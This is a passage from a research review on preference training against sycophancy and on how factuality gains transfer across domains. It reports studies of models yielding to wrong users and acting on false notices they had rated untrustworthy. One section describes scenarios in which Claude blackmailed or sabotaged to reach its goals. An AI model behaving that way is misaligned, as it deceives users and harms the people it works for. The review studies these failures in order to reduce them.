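| Qwen3, updating | +7.7 / +2.4 / +2.5 | +23.6 / −5.4 / −10.1 | −7.4 / +7.4 / +10.8 | +12.9 / +21.3 / +24.6 |
| Qwen3, joint | +17.5 / +6.9 / +13.2 | +7.7 / +3.2 / +12.0 | −0.3 / +0.4 / +1.5 | +7.2 / −2.6 / +2.6 |

Anti-pressure training made Llama-3.1 much more stubborn on EX-FEVER, where it gave up fewer right answers but also accepted far fewer corrections. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both behaviours. The difference may be because a PopQA passage often contains the answer as a name or phrase that the model can copy, whereas an EX-FEVER claim has only two possible labels. Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence then both mean switching to the other label, so a model that has learned to repeat its first label will resist pressure well but respond badly to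 evidence.

Anti-pressure training raised Qwen3's yielding rate on all four datasets, the opposite of the intended effect. Ma and colleagues call Qwen3 the hardest case because it started with low yielding and high updating. Its yielding was low, which left more room for a rise than for a fall, but its average updating rate was the lowest of the four models. Yielding also rose on EX-FEVER, where it started at 35.9% and had room to fall.

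Another explanation is that training may have pushed hard on behaviour that needed no correction. The anti-pressure pairs seem to come from questions on which the model already resisted pressure. The baseline rates imply that Llama-3.1 kept 336 of its right answers under pressure, exactly the number of its anti-pressure pairs, and for the other three models the two numbers agree to within three. Qwen3, the most resistant model, had 1,006 pairs. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start, even if the model already strongly prefers the chosen reply.

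SFT on the same chosen replies and with the same training settings slightly lowered Qwen3's yielding on three of the four datasets, so the chosen replies alone are unlikely to have caused the rise in yielding under DPO. The use of the rejected replies is a more likely cause. Likelihood displacement is one possible mechanism, and tracking the probability of the chosen replies during training would test it.

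### What counts as a trade-off

Ma and colleagues conclude that reducing one behaviour often worsens the other, even with joint training. This conclusion depends on how they count trade-offs. When training has a single goal, they record a trade-off if it achieves that goal on a dataset and the other behaviour gets worse. If training misses its goal, they record a failure, so Qwen3's anti-pressure results don't count as trade-offs. For joint training, they count any mix of better and worse results across the three measures as a trade-off.

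Four models and four datasets give 16 combinations for each training set:

| Training set | Goal achieved | Trade-offs | Goal achieved with no measure worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-pressure | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Updating | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Joint | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The rule has no minimum size for a loss. Llama-3.1's anti-pressure result on TruthfulQA counts as a trade-off because updating from the user's claim fell by 3.0 points, although updating from a reference note rose slightly. Llama-3.1 gets about 67 of the 120 test questions wrong, so 3 points is about two questions. The losses on EX-FEVER and AQuA are much too large to put down to a few questions, and they appear in both Llama models, which shows that one-sided training can make a model stubborn.

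The case against joint training is weaker. It raised the number of combinations with no loss from three to nine. In four of its seven trade-offs (Llama-3.1 on AQuA, and Qwen3 on everything except EX-FEVER), the model yielded more than before, which is a failure but not stubbornness. Another, for Gemma on EX-FEVER, comes from a fall of 0.5 points in one measure while the other two improved. The remaining two are serious, as Llama-3.2's updating from reference notes fell by 24.3 points on EX-FEVER and 17.7 points on AQuA.

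The mixture of pairs may also matter. Anti-pressure pairs made up 19% of the joint set for Llama-3.2 but 56% for Qwen3, and Ma and colleagues did not test other proportions. Persuasion-balanced training and the safety half of DuET-PD both greatly reduced yielding while keeping models open to correction, so the two goals do not always conflict.

Success on this test doesn't prove good judgement, though, because the evidence always supports the right answer. A model could get full marks by accepting every passage and rejecting every "Are you sure?", regardless of their content. Presenting the same passage as the user's claim removes one cue for this strategy, but ruling it out would require a test with misleading passages.

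### Imitating the chosen replies

The conflict also appears without DPO. When Ma and colleagues used SFT on the chosen replies alone, anti-pressure training achieved its goal in 13 combinations but produced a trade-off in nine of them. Joint SFT produced six trade-offs, one fewer than joint DPO. It also made all three measures worse for Llama-3.2 on AQuA, which doesn't count as a trade-off because nothing improved. Joint SFT and joint DPO each caused no loss in nine combinations.

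DPO mostly produced larger changes than SFT in Llama-3.1. On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure SFT reduced yielding by 10.5 points and updating by just under 10, while DPO reduced them by about 33 and about 50. But SFT lowered the model's accuracy before any challenge by 14.0 points there, twice as much as DPO did. The choice of training pairs thus seems to matter more for stubbornness than the choice between SFT and DPO, although DPO can make the stubbornness worse.

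### Evidence from inside the models

If yielding and updating use the same parts of a model, training would find it hard to change one without the other. Ma and colleagues looked for shared parts in three steps:

1. Run each question with and without the follow-up message, and record the activity of the model's neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text).
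2. Estimate how much each component's change in activity shifts the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one.
3. List the components with the largest effects for each behaviour and compare the lists.

On TruthfulQA, the top 50 neurons for yielding and the top 50 for updating had 32 to 45 in common, depending on the model. The corresponding lists of attention heads shared 26 to 35. Two random lists of neurons would share almost none.

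They also calculated the average change that each kind of message causes in the model's internal state, and treated it as a direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was between 0.40 and 0.84 for every model and dataset.

Both results have an important weakness because the comparison run contains no follow-up message. A component that responds to any second message from the user would therefore appear in both lists, and this general response would also make the two directions more alike. A neutral follow-up, such as a thank-you, would have been a better comparison.

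High similarities can also arise by chance. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, compared internal directions for abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones, and at first found a similarity of 0.785. After shuffling the labels, which should have destroyed any real relationship, Lee still found similarities of 0.6 to 0.9 and withdrew the result. Lee derived the directions by comparing answers that changed with answers that did not, so the finding doesn't directly refute Ma and colleagues' results, but it does make a similarity of 0.6 hard to interpret without a shuffled comparison.

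A more practical test is to try to separate the two behaviours by intervening in the model. Ma and colleagues steered the models by adding a direction to their internal states while they answered. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both kinds of updating improved. After they removed the overlap between the directions for the two behaviours, the number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

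The gain is modest, as they acknowledge. Llama-3.2's best setting reduced yielding by 4.4 points (about two questions) and raised both updating rates by 1.3 points (about one question). Gemma's best setting improved more, reducing yielding by 10.3 points and raising the updating rates by 6.2 and 9.9 points, but it used the original directions.

### Room to reason

The length of the reply changes how strongly the two behaviours seem to conflict. Lee told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them write a free reply before recording their final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 MMLU questions:

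| Longest reply allowed | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With longer replies, the model gave up somewhat more right answers but corrected many more wrong ones. A benchmark that counts only the right answers given up would rate the longer replies as worse.

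Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it gives up and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then accuracy rises when

a < c / (c + k)

When challenged on a set of school science questions, OLMo 2 7B gave up 12.8% of its right answers and corrected 36.8% of its wrong ones. At those rates, the losses and gains would cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 74%. The model started at 76.6%, so its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although a change that small could be noise.

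Lee also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the same probe helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With long replies, it added nothing to a prediction based on the model's confidence. The two behaviours may therefore appear to share a mechanism partly because short replies left the models no space to work out whether the user was right. Lee did not train the models to resist, so it remains unclear whether longer replies would also reduce the trade-offs from DPO.

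### Yielding as part of a wider habit

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* extends the argument for a shared mechanism by treating yielding to a user as one case of a general and useful habit of revising answers using whatever information appears in the conversation. The researchers added a claim supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice questions and varied its source. Models followed experts and textbooks more often than the user, and the user more often than an unnamed acquaintance. It made little difference whether the answer was meant for the user or only for a private grader, which counts against the idea that the models agreed in order to please the user.

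The experimenters then compared six models on a set of questions where the claim was right for half and wrong for the rest. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. The other models followed the same pattern: those that deferred less to users also responded less to credible sources.

This correlation doesn't show that Opus 5 has worse judgement. Sonnet 5 must have followed the credible source in nearly every case, including when the source was wrong. The experimenters also point out that some models hold their answers more firmly than others, and a firm model will resist every kind of claim. To reduce this problem, they compared each model with itself, with and without anti-sycophancy prompts and, for the open-weight models, steering. The falls in deference to users and to credible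 sources were correlated at 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the two open-weight ones.

They also found the 1,000 individual weights (out of billions) that best supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. General abilities stayed about the same. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding to pushback after it had answered fell from 84.7% to 48.6% on new questions, but it also became less responsive to reliable corrections. The next table gives the average shift in log-odds towards the claimed answer:

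| Claim | Llama-3.1-8B: before → after | Qwen2.5-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the change weakened the model's response to sound corrections more than its response to the user's errors. Qwen did better, losing about a quarter of its response to sound corrections and over 40% of its response to the user's errors. When the experimenters repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% of the weights were the same as in the original search. For a search based on plain factual recall, the overlap was about 1%. This is stronger evidence of a partly shared mechanism than the overlap found by Ma and colleagues, because it includes both an intervention and a suitable control.

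The experiments are still weak evidence of what training can achieve, because they involved no fine-tuning. Prompts, steering and pruning all work with the mechanisms a model already has. DPO can change those mechanisms, and preference pairs that reward both behaviours create training pressure to separate the two. The experimenters expect that this separation will probably require targeted training.

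### What a model still detects after DPO

A model can resist selectively only if it can tell, at least roughly, when the user is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested whether this ability survives DPO by training Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on 1,000 preference pairs. The prompts took the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", and the chosen reply corrected the user when X was wrong and agreed when it was right.

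A control version used the same prompts and the same amount of training but randomly swapped the chosen and rejected replies, so the model had no consistent preference to learn.

Pandey also trained a probe to tell from a model's internal states whether the user's belief was wrong, then tested it on plain true and false statements. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

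| Model | Agreement with wrong users: before → after | Probe score before | After DPO | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% → 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% → 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

DPO greatly changed the models' replies but barely changed what the probe could detect. Both falls in the probe's score were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. This suggests that training changed how the models used a signal they already had. Zephyr fits this pattern, although its replies changed in the opposite direction. It agreed with wrong users 3.6 times as often as Mistral 7B, the model its developers started from, yet much the same attention heads remained important.

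A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Pandey therefore also switched off the attention heads that carried the signal in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads evidently help the model resist wrong users, but it can judge isolated statements without them.

The behavioural result needs more caution. The evaluation set had only 50 questions, so Mistral's final 2% is probably a single answer. Pandey gives no agreement rate for the control models, so the control supports only the claim about the probe. Pandey also doesn't report how often the trained models agreed with users who were right. The balanced pairs should have discouraged blanket disagreement, but without that figure we can't tell whether they did. The models also had no earlier answer to defend, so the experiment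 tests whether they reject false claims, not whether they stay consistent over a conversation.

A detectable signal may also be too weak to make a model much more selective. Lee used internal states to predict whether a model's first answer was right, with a score of 0.81 on the same scale, and steered the model towards keeping its answer only when the prediction was favourable. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Steering based on the true labels raised it by 6.9 points.

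## Tests on subjects and question types outside the training data

Ma and colleagues tested their trained models on new questions from the same four datasets that had supplied the training pairs. People who use a chat model ask about other subjects, want other kinds of answer and argue in other ways. "Another domain" can mean any of four changes, and a model may cope with one but not another:

- New topics: the model trains on questions about some people or subjects and answers questions about others.
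- A new answer format: it trains on essays and then has to pick from a list, or trains on replies and then has to act.
- A new kind of pressure: it trains against "Are you sure?" and then meets an invented citation or an emotional appeal.
- Longer conversations: it trains on replies to one or a few objections and then faces a user who objects 25 times.

Most transfer tests change the topic. Many also change the format, so it is hard to tell which change caused a drop in performance. Only a few change the pressure put on the model, and no experiment has trained a model on short conversations and tested it on very long ones.

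### How much of a gain carries over

The best-controlled comparison measures the general quality of answers, not their accuracy. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained the base Llama-3.1-8B model to summarise Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles, which differ in both topic and style. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. The figures are the share of comparisons that Llama won.

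| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO without SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO scored 30.3 points higher than SFT on Reddit summaries and 22.0 points higher on news, so nearly three-quarters of its gain carried over to news. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, because its scores on the two kinds of text differ by 31.8 points and GRPO's by only 3.8. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. It did only as well as DPO on news, and its gap is smaller because it improved Reddit summaries much less.

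The table also gives a reason to run SFT first. Skipping it cost DPO less than 5 points on Reddit but 20 on news.

In a second test, the model was trained on answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions. The scores hardly differed between the two subjects. However, DPO raised the cooking score only from 60.1% to 61.5%, so the small gap may simply mean that training had very little effect on either subject.

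### Scoring each sentence

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of factual accuracy on new topics. Its method addresses a weakness in earlier factual preference pairs, which label a whole answer as chosen even if parts of it are false.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the text before it. Let r be the change in one sentence's log-probability since the start of training. The margin in the ordinary DPO loss is then

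margin = (sum of r over all chosen sentences) − (sum of r over all rejected sentences)

Suppose the chosen answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the rejected answer has five of each. DPO pushes up the two false sentences in the chosen answer and pushes down the five true ones in the rejected answer. Seven of the 20 sentences therefore get a push in the wrong direction. Mask-DPO leaves them out:

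margin = (sum of r over true chosen sentences) − (sum of r over false rejected sentences)

Gu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write several answers to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to spot false sentences, labelled every sentence. For each question, the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences formed the preference pair for training. One test used 177 questions on topics absent from the training set, and the other used a different kind of task, writing biographies.

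| Model | New questions: ANAH-v2 | New questions: FActScore | Biographies: FActScore | Biographies: true / false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released 8B model | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.4% | 23.4% | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |
| Released 70B model | 53.4% | 21.9% | 40.5% | 23.6 / 31.6 |

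FActScore is an average over answers, so it does not equal the ratio of the average counts in the last column.

Mask-DPO gains 28.3 points when scored by ANAH-v2, the annotator that also labelled its training data. On the same questions, it gains 6.1 points on FActScore, which played no part in training. The advantage of masking over ordinary DPO is also smaller on FActScore, at 2.1 points compared with 9.1 on ANAH-v2. Mask-DPO improves results on both measures, but the model probably learned some of ANAH-v2's preferences along with the facts.

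Mask-DPO raised the biography score by 9.1 points, nearly matching a model almost nine times as large, but the larger model's biographies contain about twice as many true statements. Mask-DPO more than halved the false statements and also removed over a quarter of the true ones. The method of Tian and colleagues (second row of the table) came within 1.4 points of Mask-DPO's score and kept more of the true statements. The experiment doesn't show whether masking itself helps transfer, because it includes no biography score for unmasked DPO with ANAH-v2 labels.

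### More topics or more questions

The 8,046 training questions cover 2,682 topics, with three questions on each. To find out which kind of variety matters more, Gu and colleagues cut the training set either by dropping topics or by dropping questions within topics. These are the ANAH-v2 scores on the new questions:

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
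|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| 5,364 | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

For the same number of questions, covering more topics improved results by 4.0 points in the smallest set and 1.5 points in the middle one, so a developer with a fixed number of pairs should spread them across many topics.

Broad coverage might help because some training topic is then more likely to be close to a test topic. Gu and colleagues tested this by using Llama's own internal representations to split the training topics into those nearer to the test topics and those farther away. Training on the near group gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the far group. When they measured distance with a different model's representations, the gap was below 1 point, about the same as between two random groups. They propose that each model stores topics in its own network, and that correcting one topic also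 corrects its neighbours.

Closeness can explain only a small part of the transfer. The far group alone raised the score by almost 20 points over the released model, while the difference between near and far was 4.5 points. Most of the improvement must come from something that applies to any topic, such as a habit of leaving out doubtful sentences. The trained model's answers to the new questions were shorter, averaging about 4.0 sentences instead of 5.3. They still contained more true sentences in total by ANAH-v2's count (548 against 461), so omission doesn't fully explain the improvement on that measure. By FActScore's count, the number of true statements stayed the same.

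Gu and colleagues also argue that training changed the model's knowledge itself. Picking the best of 256 attempts at each question gave 94.1% after training and 81.0% before, so sampling more answers from the released model did not close the gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks because ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the answers, and a short answer is easier to get entirely right.

### From short answers to other formats

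In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on short factual questions and then tested whether the benefits reached other formats. Each question has one right answer, so a model cannot raise its score by leaving things out. The researchers had noticed that a model that misses a question often gets it right in one of eight more varied attempts, which means it has the knowledge but doesn't use it reliably.

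GPT-4 wrote about 181,000 questions in Chinese from popular entries in an online encyclopedia, covering 21 subject areas. The model being trained answered each question eight times. A verifier compared the answers with the standard one, and right and wrong attempts at the same question became preference pairs. These are the results of DPO on 24,000 of the questions:

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen2-7B: before → after | Baichuan1: before → after |
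|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | Answer new questions of the training kind | 56.3% → 58.8% | 48.2% → 57.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite a misconception | 52.8% → 54.5% | 30.2% → 33.8% |
| HalluQA | Answer misleading questions in Chinese | 46.4% → 49.8% | 32.0% → 38.4% |
| CMMLU | Choose from several options | 80.9% → 82.2% | 48.9% → 50.1% |
| HaluEval | Judge whether an answer is false | 52.3% → 54.0% | 50.4% → 50.6% |

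Both models' scores improved on all four outside tests, by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen2 and 2.9 for Baichuan1. Improvement across all four tests is more persuasive than any single gain. Qwen2's gain on TruthfulQA, for example, was only 14 more correct answers out of 817. HaluEval scores stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, so Baichuan1 in particular gained almost no ability to recognise false answers.

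Zhang and colleagues also retrained the models with three earlier methods based on open-ended questions, including FLAME. On Qwen2, all three lowered the CMMLU and HaluEval scores, which is consistent with FLAME not improving multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores. But they raised HalluQA scores slightly more than short-question training did, and on Baichuan1 they raised CMMLU scores. The claim that open-ended training generalises badly therefore holds only for some formats and models. Chaduvula and colleagues also found that training on open-ended chat data with F-DPO improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores.

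The study then compared training methods on Baichuan1. The last column shows the average change across the five tests above and AlignBench, a test of general abilities.

| Training | FactualBench | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on one right answer per question | 51.3% | +1.3 |
| SFT on all right answers | 52.4% | +0.3 |
| DPO, 24,000 questions | 57.4% | +3.9 |
| DPO, full training set | 58.3% | +5.0 |
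| SFT, then DPO | 54.7% | +4.0 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 57.2% | +4.1 |

DPO did much better than SFT, even with fewer questions. Neither running SFT first nor combining the two losses beat DPO alone on the full training set, though both had a slightly higher average than DPO alone on the smaller one. This is consistent with the advantage of SFT in the Reddit experiment, where Karouzos and colleagues started from a pretrained model that still had to learn the task. Baichuan1 was already a finished chat model, and the extra SFT used its own answers, so it had little to learn from them.

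The source of the answers mattered far more than the order of the stages. When Baichuan1 wrote the chosen answers with access to the encyclopedia entry and the rejected ones without it, its FactualBench score fell from 48.2% to 18.2%. With GPT-4's standard answers as the chosen ones and Baichuan1's mistakes as the rejected ones, the score fell to 5.4%. When both answers came from GPT-4, it was 49.1%. Gu and colleagues found a similar drop, from 49.2% to 39.4%, when Llama had a reference document only for writing the chosen answers. Three groups, including the one behind FLAME's pilot, have now found that DPO can make a model less accurate when the chosen answers are correct but come from a better-informed source than the rejected ones.

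### Transfer by saying less

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tests how SFT without preference pairs transfers between biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. Each model wrote ten texts about every subject, and a program split them into claims. A probe on the model's internal states predicted which claims were true, and the model was trained on texts rebuilt from the claims predicted to be true. If no claims were left, the training example was a refusal.

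The next table shows the results when Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on one subject and wrote about another. The experimenters counted a claim as supported if the relevant reference text backed it.

| Test subject | Training subject | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Biographies | Plots | 68.6% | 13.7 | 44.5% |
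| Biographies | Medical terms | 56.8% | 9.3 | 3.1% |
| Plots | None | 13.6% | 10.0 | 0.0% |
| Plots | Biographies | 59.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Plots | Medical terms | 54.1% | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Medical terms | None | 34.6% | 66.4 | 0.0% |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 53.6% | 23.9 | 0.0% |
| Medical terms | Plots | 52.0% | 18.8 | 0.7% |

Training on the test subject itself did better still, with 76.6% for biographies, 70.9% for plots and 68.8% for medical terms. Training on other subjects also produced large gains, but answers about biographies and medical terms became much shorter. A biography contained about 19 supported claims before training and about nine after training on plots, which also led the model to refuse to write almost half of the biographies.

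Brevity alone can raise the share of supported claims. In a control that kept random claims, true or not, training on biographies raised this share in new biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, which is half the gain from keeping the claims the probe judged true. The experimenters did not run this control across subjects, so much of the improvement on biographies after training on other subjects may come from shorter answers. Brevity is less likely to explain Mistral's results on plots, because its answers kept the same number of claims. Llama-2-7B-Chat was less successful on plots, and training on medical terms lowered its score there from 47.4% to 46.4%.

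### From doubting a claim to refusing to act

A model that works with tools can reject a false claim in words and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models false notices, such as a demand for payment or a change of venue, and then a user's request to deal with them using simulated tools. The models carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy, depending on the model.

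The experimenters then trained two models, again with SFT alone, on 249 generated false notices with refusals and 249 genuine ones with the correct action. The test used 204 real attacks from archives of fact-checks and scam text messages, so the topics and the source of the falsehoods were new, but the tools were the same as in training.

| Model and procedure | Acted on attacks: untrained → trained | Completed genuine requests: untrained → trained |
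|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates the notice first | 77.5% → 27.3% | 97.5% → 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2% → 70.9% | 97.5% → 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rates the notice first | 86.8% → 15.5% | 97.5% → 83.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6% → 43.8% | 97.5% → 99.0% |

Training on generated falsehoods clearly helped the models resist real ones when they first had to rate the notice's credibility. Without the rating step, the effect was much weaker, and for Llama it varied so much between the three training runs that it could be zero. Few real users ask for a credibility rating before making a request, so the rows without one are a better guide to ordinary use.

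Kanaan and colleagues mostly compare the trained models with a control trained only on genuine notices. This makes the defence look stronger, because the control was more likely to act on attacks than the untrained model (97.2% against 77.5% for Llama with the rating). Pairing a refusal with a harmful action would be a natural use of DPO, but the researchers did not try it.

### New kinds of pressure and longer conversations

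Transfer to new kinds of pressure matters most for conversational consistency, and most of the direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) trained five models with GRPO to resist pressure from claimed authority, then tested them on other forms of pressure. Sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 points when the user hinted at an answer in the original question, but by only 0 to 4 points when the user challenged the model's earlier answer. Learning to resist suggestions may therefore do little to help a model keep its answer when challenged.

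Beigi and colleagues changed only the wording of the challenge, from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to a more tentative objection. Their reinforcement-learning method did 9% better than its SFT version under the new wording, and 5.2% to 9.2% better on other datasets. They did not include DPO in this comparison.

The effects of persuasion-balanced training with DPO carried over from trivia debates to commonsense questions and to a bare "Are you sure?". Pan and colleagues shifted their models' bias towards the user or the assistant in philosophical debates by training on examples about coloured objects. Transfer can also be unwelcome. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, preference data containing almost no objections made OLMo 3 more willing to yield. DPO can evidently change how a model responds to kinds of pressure it never trained on, but the direction of the change depends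 on the preference pairs.

The largest remaining gap is in tests of longer conversations. DuET-PD trained and tested its models on three-turn conversations, and it found a large difference between knowledge and safety questions even though the training data included both. In the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, most of OLMo 3 Instruct's reversals came after the fifth turn, so running that test on the DuET-PD models would show whether their resistance lasts beyond three turns.

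### Training on cases like the test

Some gains have not been tested for transfer. In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to three models using 1,000 questions about caring for people with conditions such as dementia. They tested the models on 500 other questions of the same kind, which language models had written from published material on caregiving. A judge's score for factual correctness rose from 0.730 to 0.782 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.706 to 0.755 for Mistral-7B and from 0.522 to 0.720 for a small DeepSeek model.

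The pairs had little to do with accuracy. The instructions called for accurate terminology in both answers, but specified that the chosen one should be short, simple and friendly, and the rejected one twice as long, cold and full of medical prescriptions. The judge compared each reply with a model-written reference answer, so a reply that made the same points in a similar way might have scored better without being more truthful. The results don't show whether the models became more accurate about other illnesses, or would correct a carer who was wrong.

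Improvement on cases similar to the training data can also be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%. When the training replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. However, training of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits.

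A very different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked better. It matched the best result on the test with about 1/28 as much text, and the model trained on it also did better on the audits. The quality of the replies was essential, because omitting the step in which Claude revised them to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave) brought the misconduct rate back up to 19%.

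These experiments mostly used SFT, with some reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effects of DPO. They also concern harmful actions, not false claims. They are still relevant to how DPO models should be tested, because a lower flip rate on the kind of challenge used in training might likewise not extend to other kinds.

### Transfer tests compared

The first group of rows covers DPO, including runs that began with SFT. The rows marked SFT or reinforcement learning did not use DPO.

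| Study | Training data | Test data | Kind of shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Biographies | Biographies of other people | New topics | True statements 70.1% → 89.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | Factual questions | Questions on other topics | New topics | FActScore 19.4% → 25.6% |
| Gu and colleagues | Factual questions | Biographies | New topics and task | FActScore 30.3% → 39.4%, with fewer true statements |
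| Zhang and colleagues | Short factual questions | Four other factual tests | New topics and formats | Average gains of 2.0 and 2.9 points |
| FLAME | Instructions and factual prompts | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | New topics and format | No gain |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Chat pairs with factual labels | Multiple-choice TruthfulQA | New topics and format | F-DPO 50.0% → 58.5%; standard DPO 50.0% → 47.2% |
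| Chaduvula and colleagues | Chat pairs with factual labels | AlpacaEval | New prompts | Little change in hallucination |
| Janiak and colleagues | General and safety prompts | AlpacaEval; sequential instructions | New prompts | 5.7 and 9.2 points above SFT |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries | News summaries | New topics and style | Beat human summaries in 36% of cases; reinforcement learning 26% |
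| Karouzos and colleagues | Reddit summaries | News summaries | New topics and style | 22.0 points above SFT, compared with 30.3 on Reddit |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Engineering answers | Cooking answers | New topics | 1.4 points above SFT |
| Lin, Seto and colleagues | One preference dataset | Five others | New topics and tasks | Ranking accuracy 76.7% at home, 63.5% elsewhere |
| Razin, Lin and colleagues | Maths pairs | Chat and code pairs | New topics and tasks | Ranking accuracy 97.2% at home, 51.7% elsewhere |
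| Razin, Lin and colleagues | Chat pairs | Maths and code pairs | New topics and tasks | Ranking accuracy 64.6% at home, 72.0% elsewhere |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Trivia debates | Commonsense debates; "Are you sure?" | New topics; new pressure | Improved on both |
| Tan and colleagues | Knowledge and safety dialogues | New questions of both kinds | None | Gave up 73.5% of right answers on knowledge, 14.0% on safety |
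| Pan and colleagues | Disputes about invented facts | Philosophical and policy debates | New topics and style | Bias moved in the trained direction |
| Blank and colleagues | General pairs with almost no objections | Objections to correct answers | New pressure | Yielding rose from 12.5% to 31.6% |
| Umucu and colleagues | Caregiving questions | Other caregiving questions | None | Correctness score 0.730 → 0.782 for Llama |
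| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (SFT) | One of three subjects | The other two | New topics | Mostly more accurate, often much shorter |
| Kanaan and colleagues (SFT) | Generated false notices | Real attacks | New topics and sources | Fewer harmful actions; weaker without a rating |
| Kutasov and colleagues (mostly SFT) | Scenarios like the test | Separate audits | New situations | No reduction in misbehaviour |
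| *Pressure, What Pressure?* (reinforcement learning) | Pressure from authority | Hints; challenges to an answer | New pressure | Sycophancy down 15 to 17 points; 0 to 4 points |
| Beigi and colleagues (reinforcement learning) | One wording of a challenge | Another wording | New wording | 9% better than SFT |
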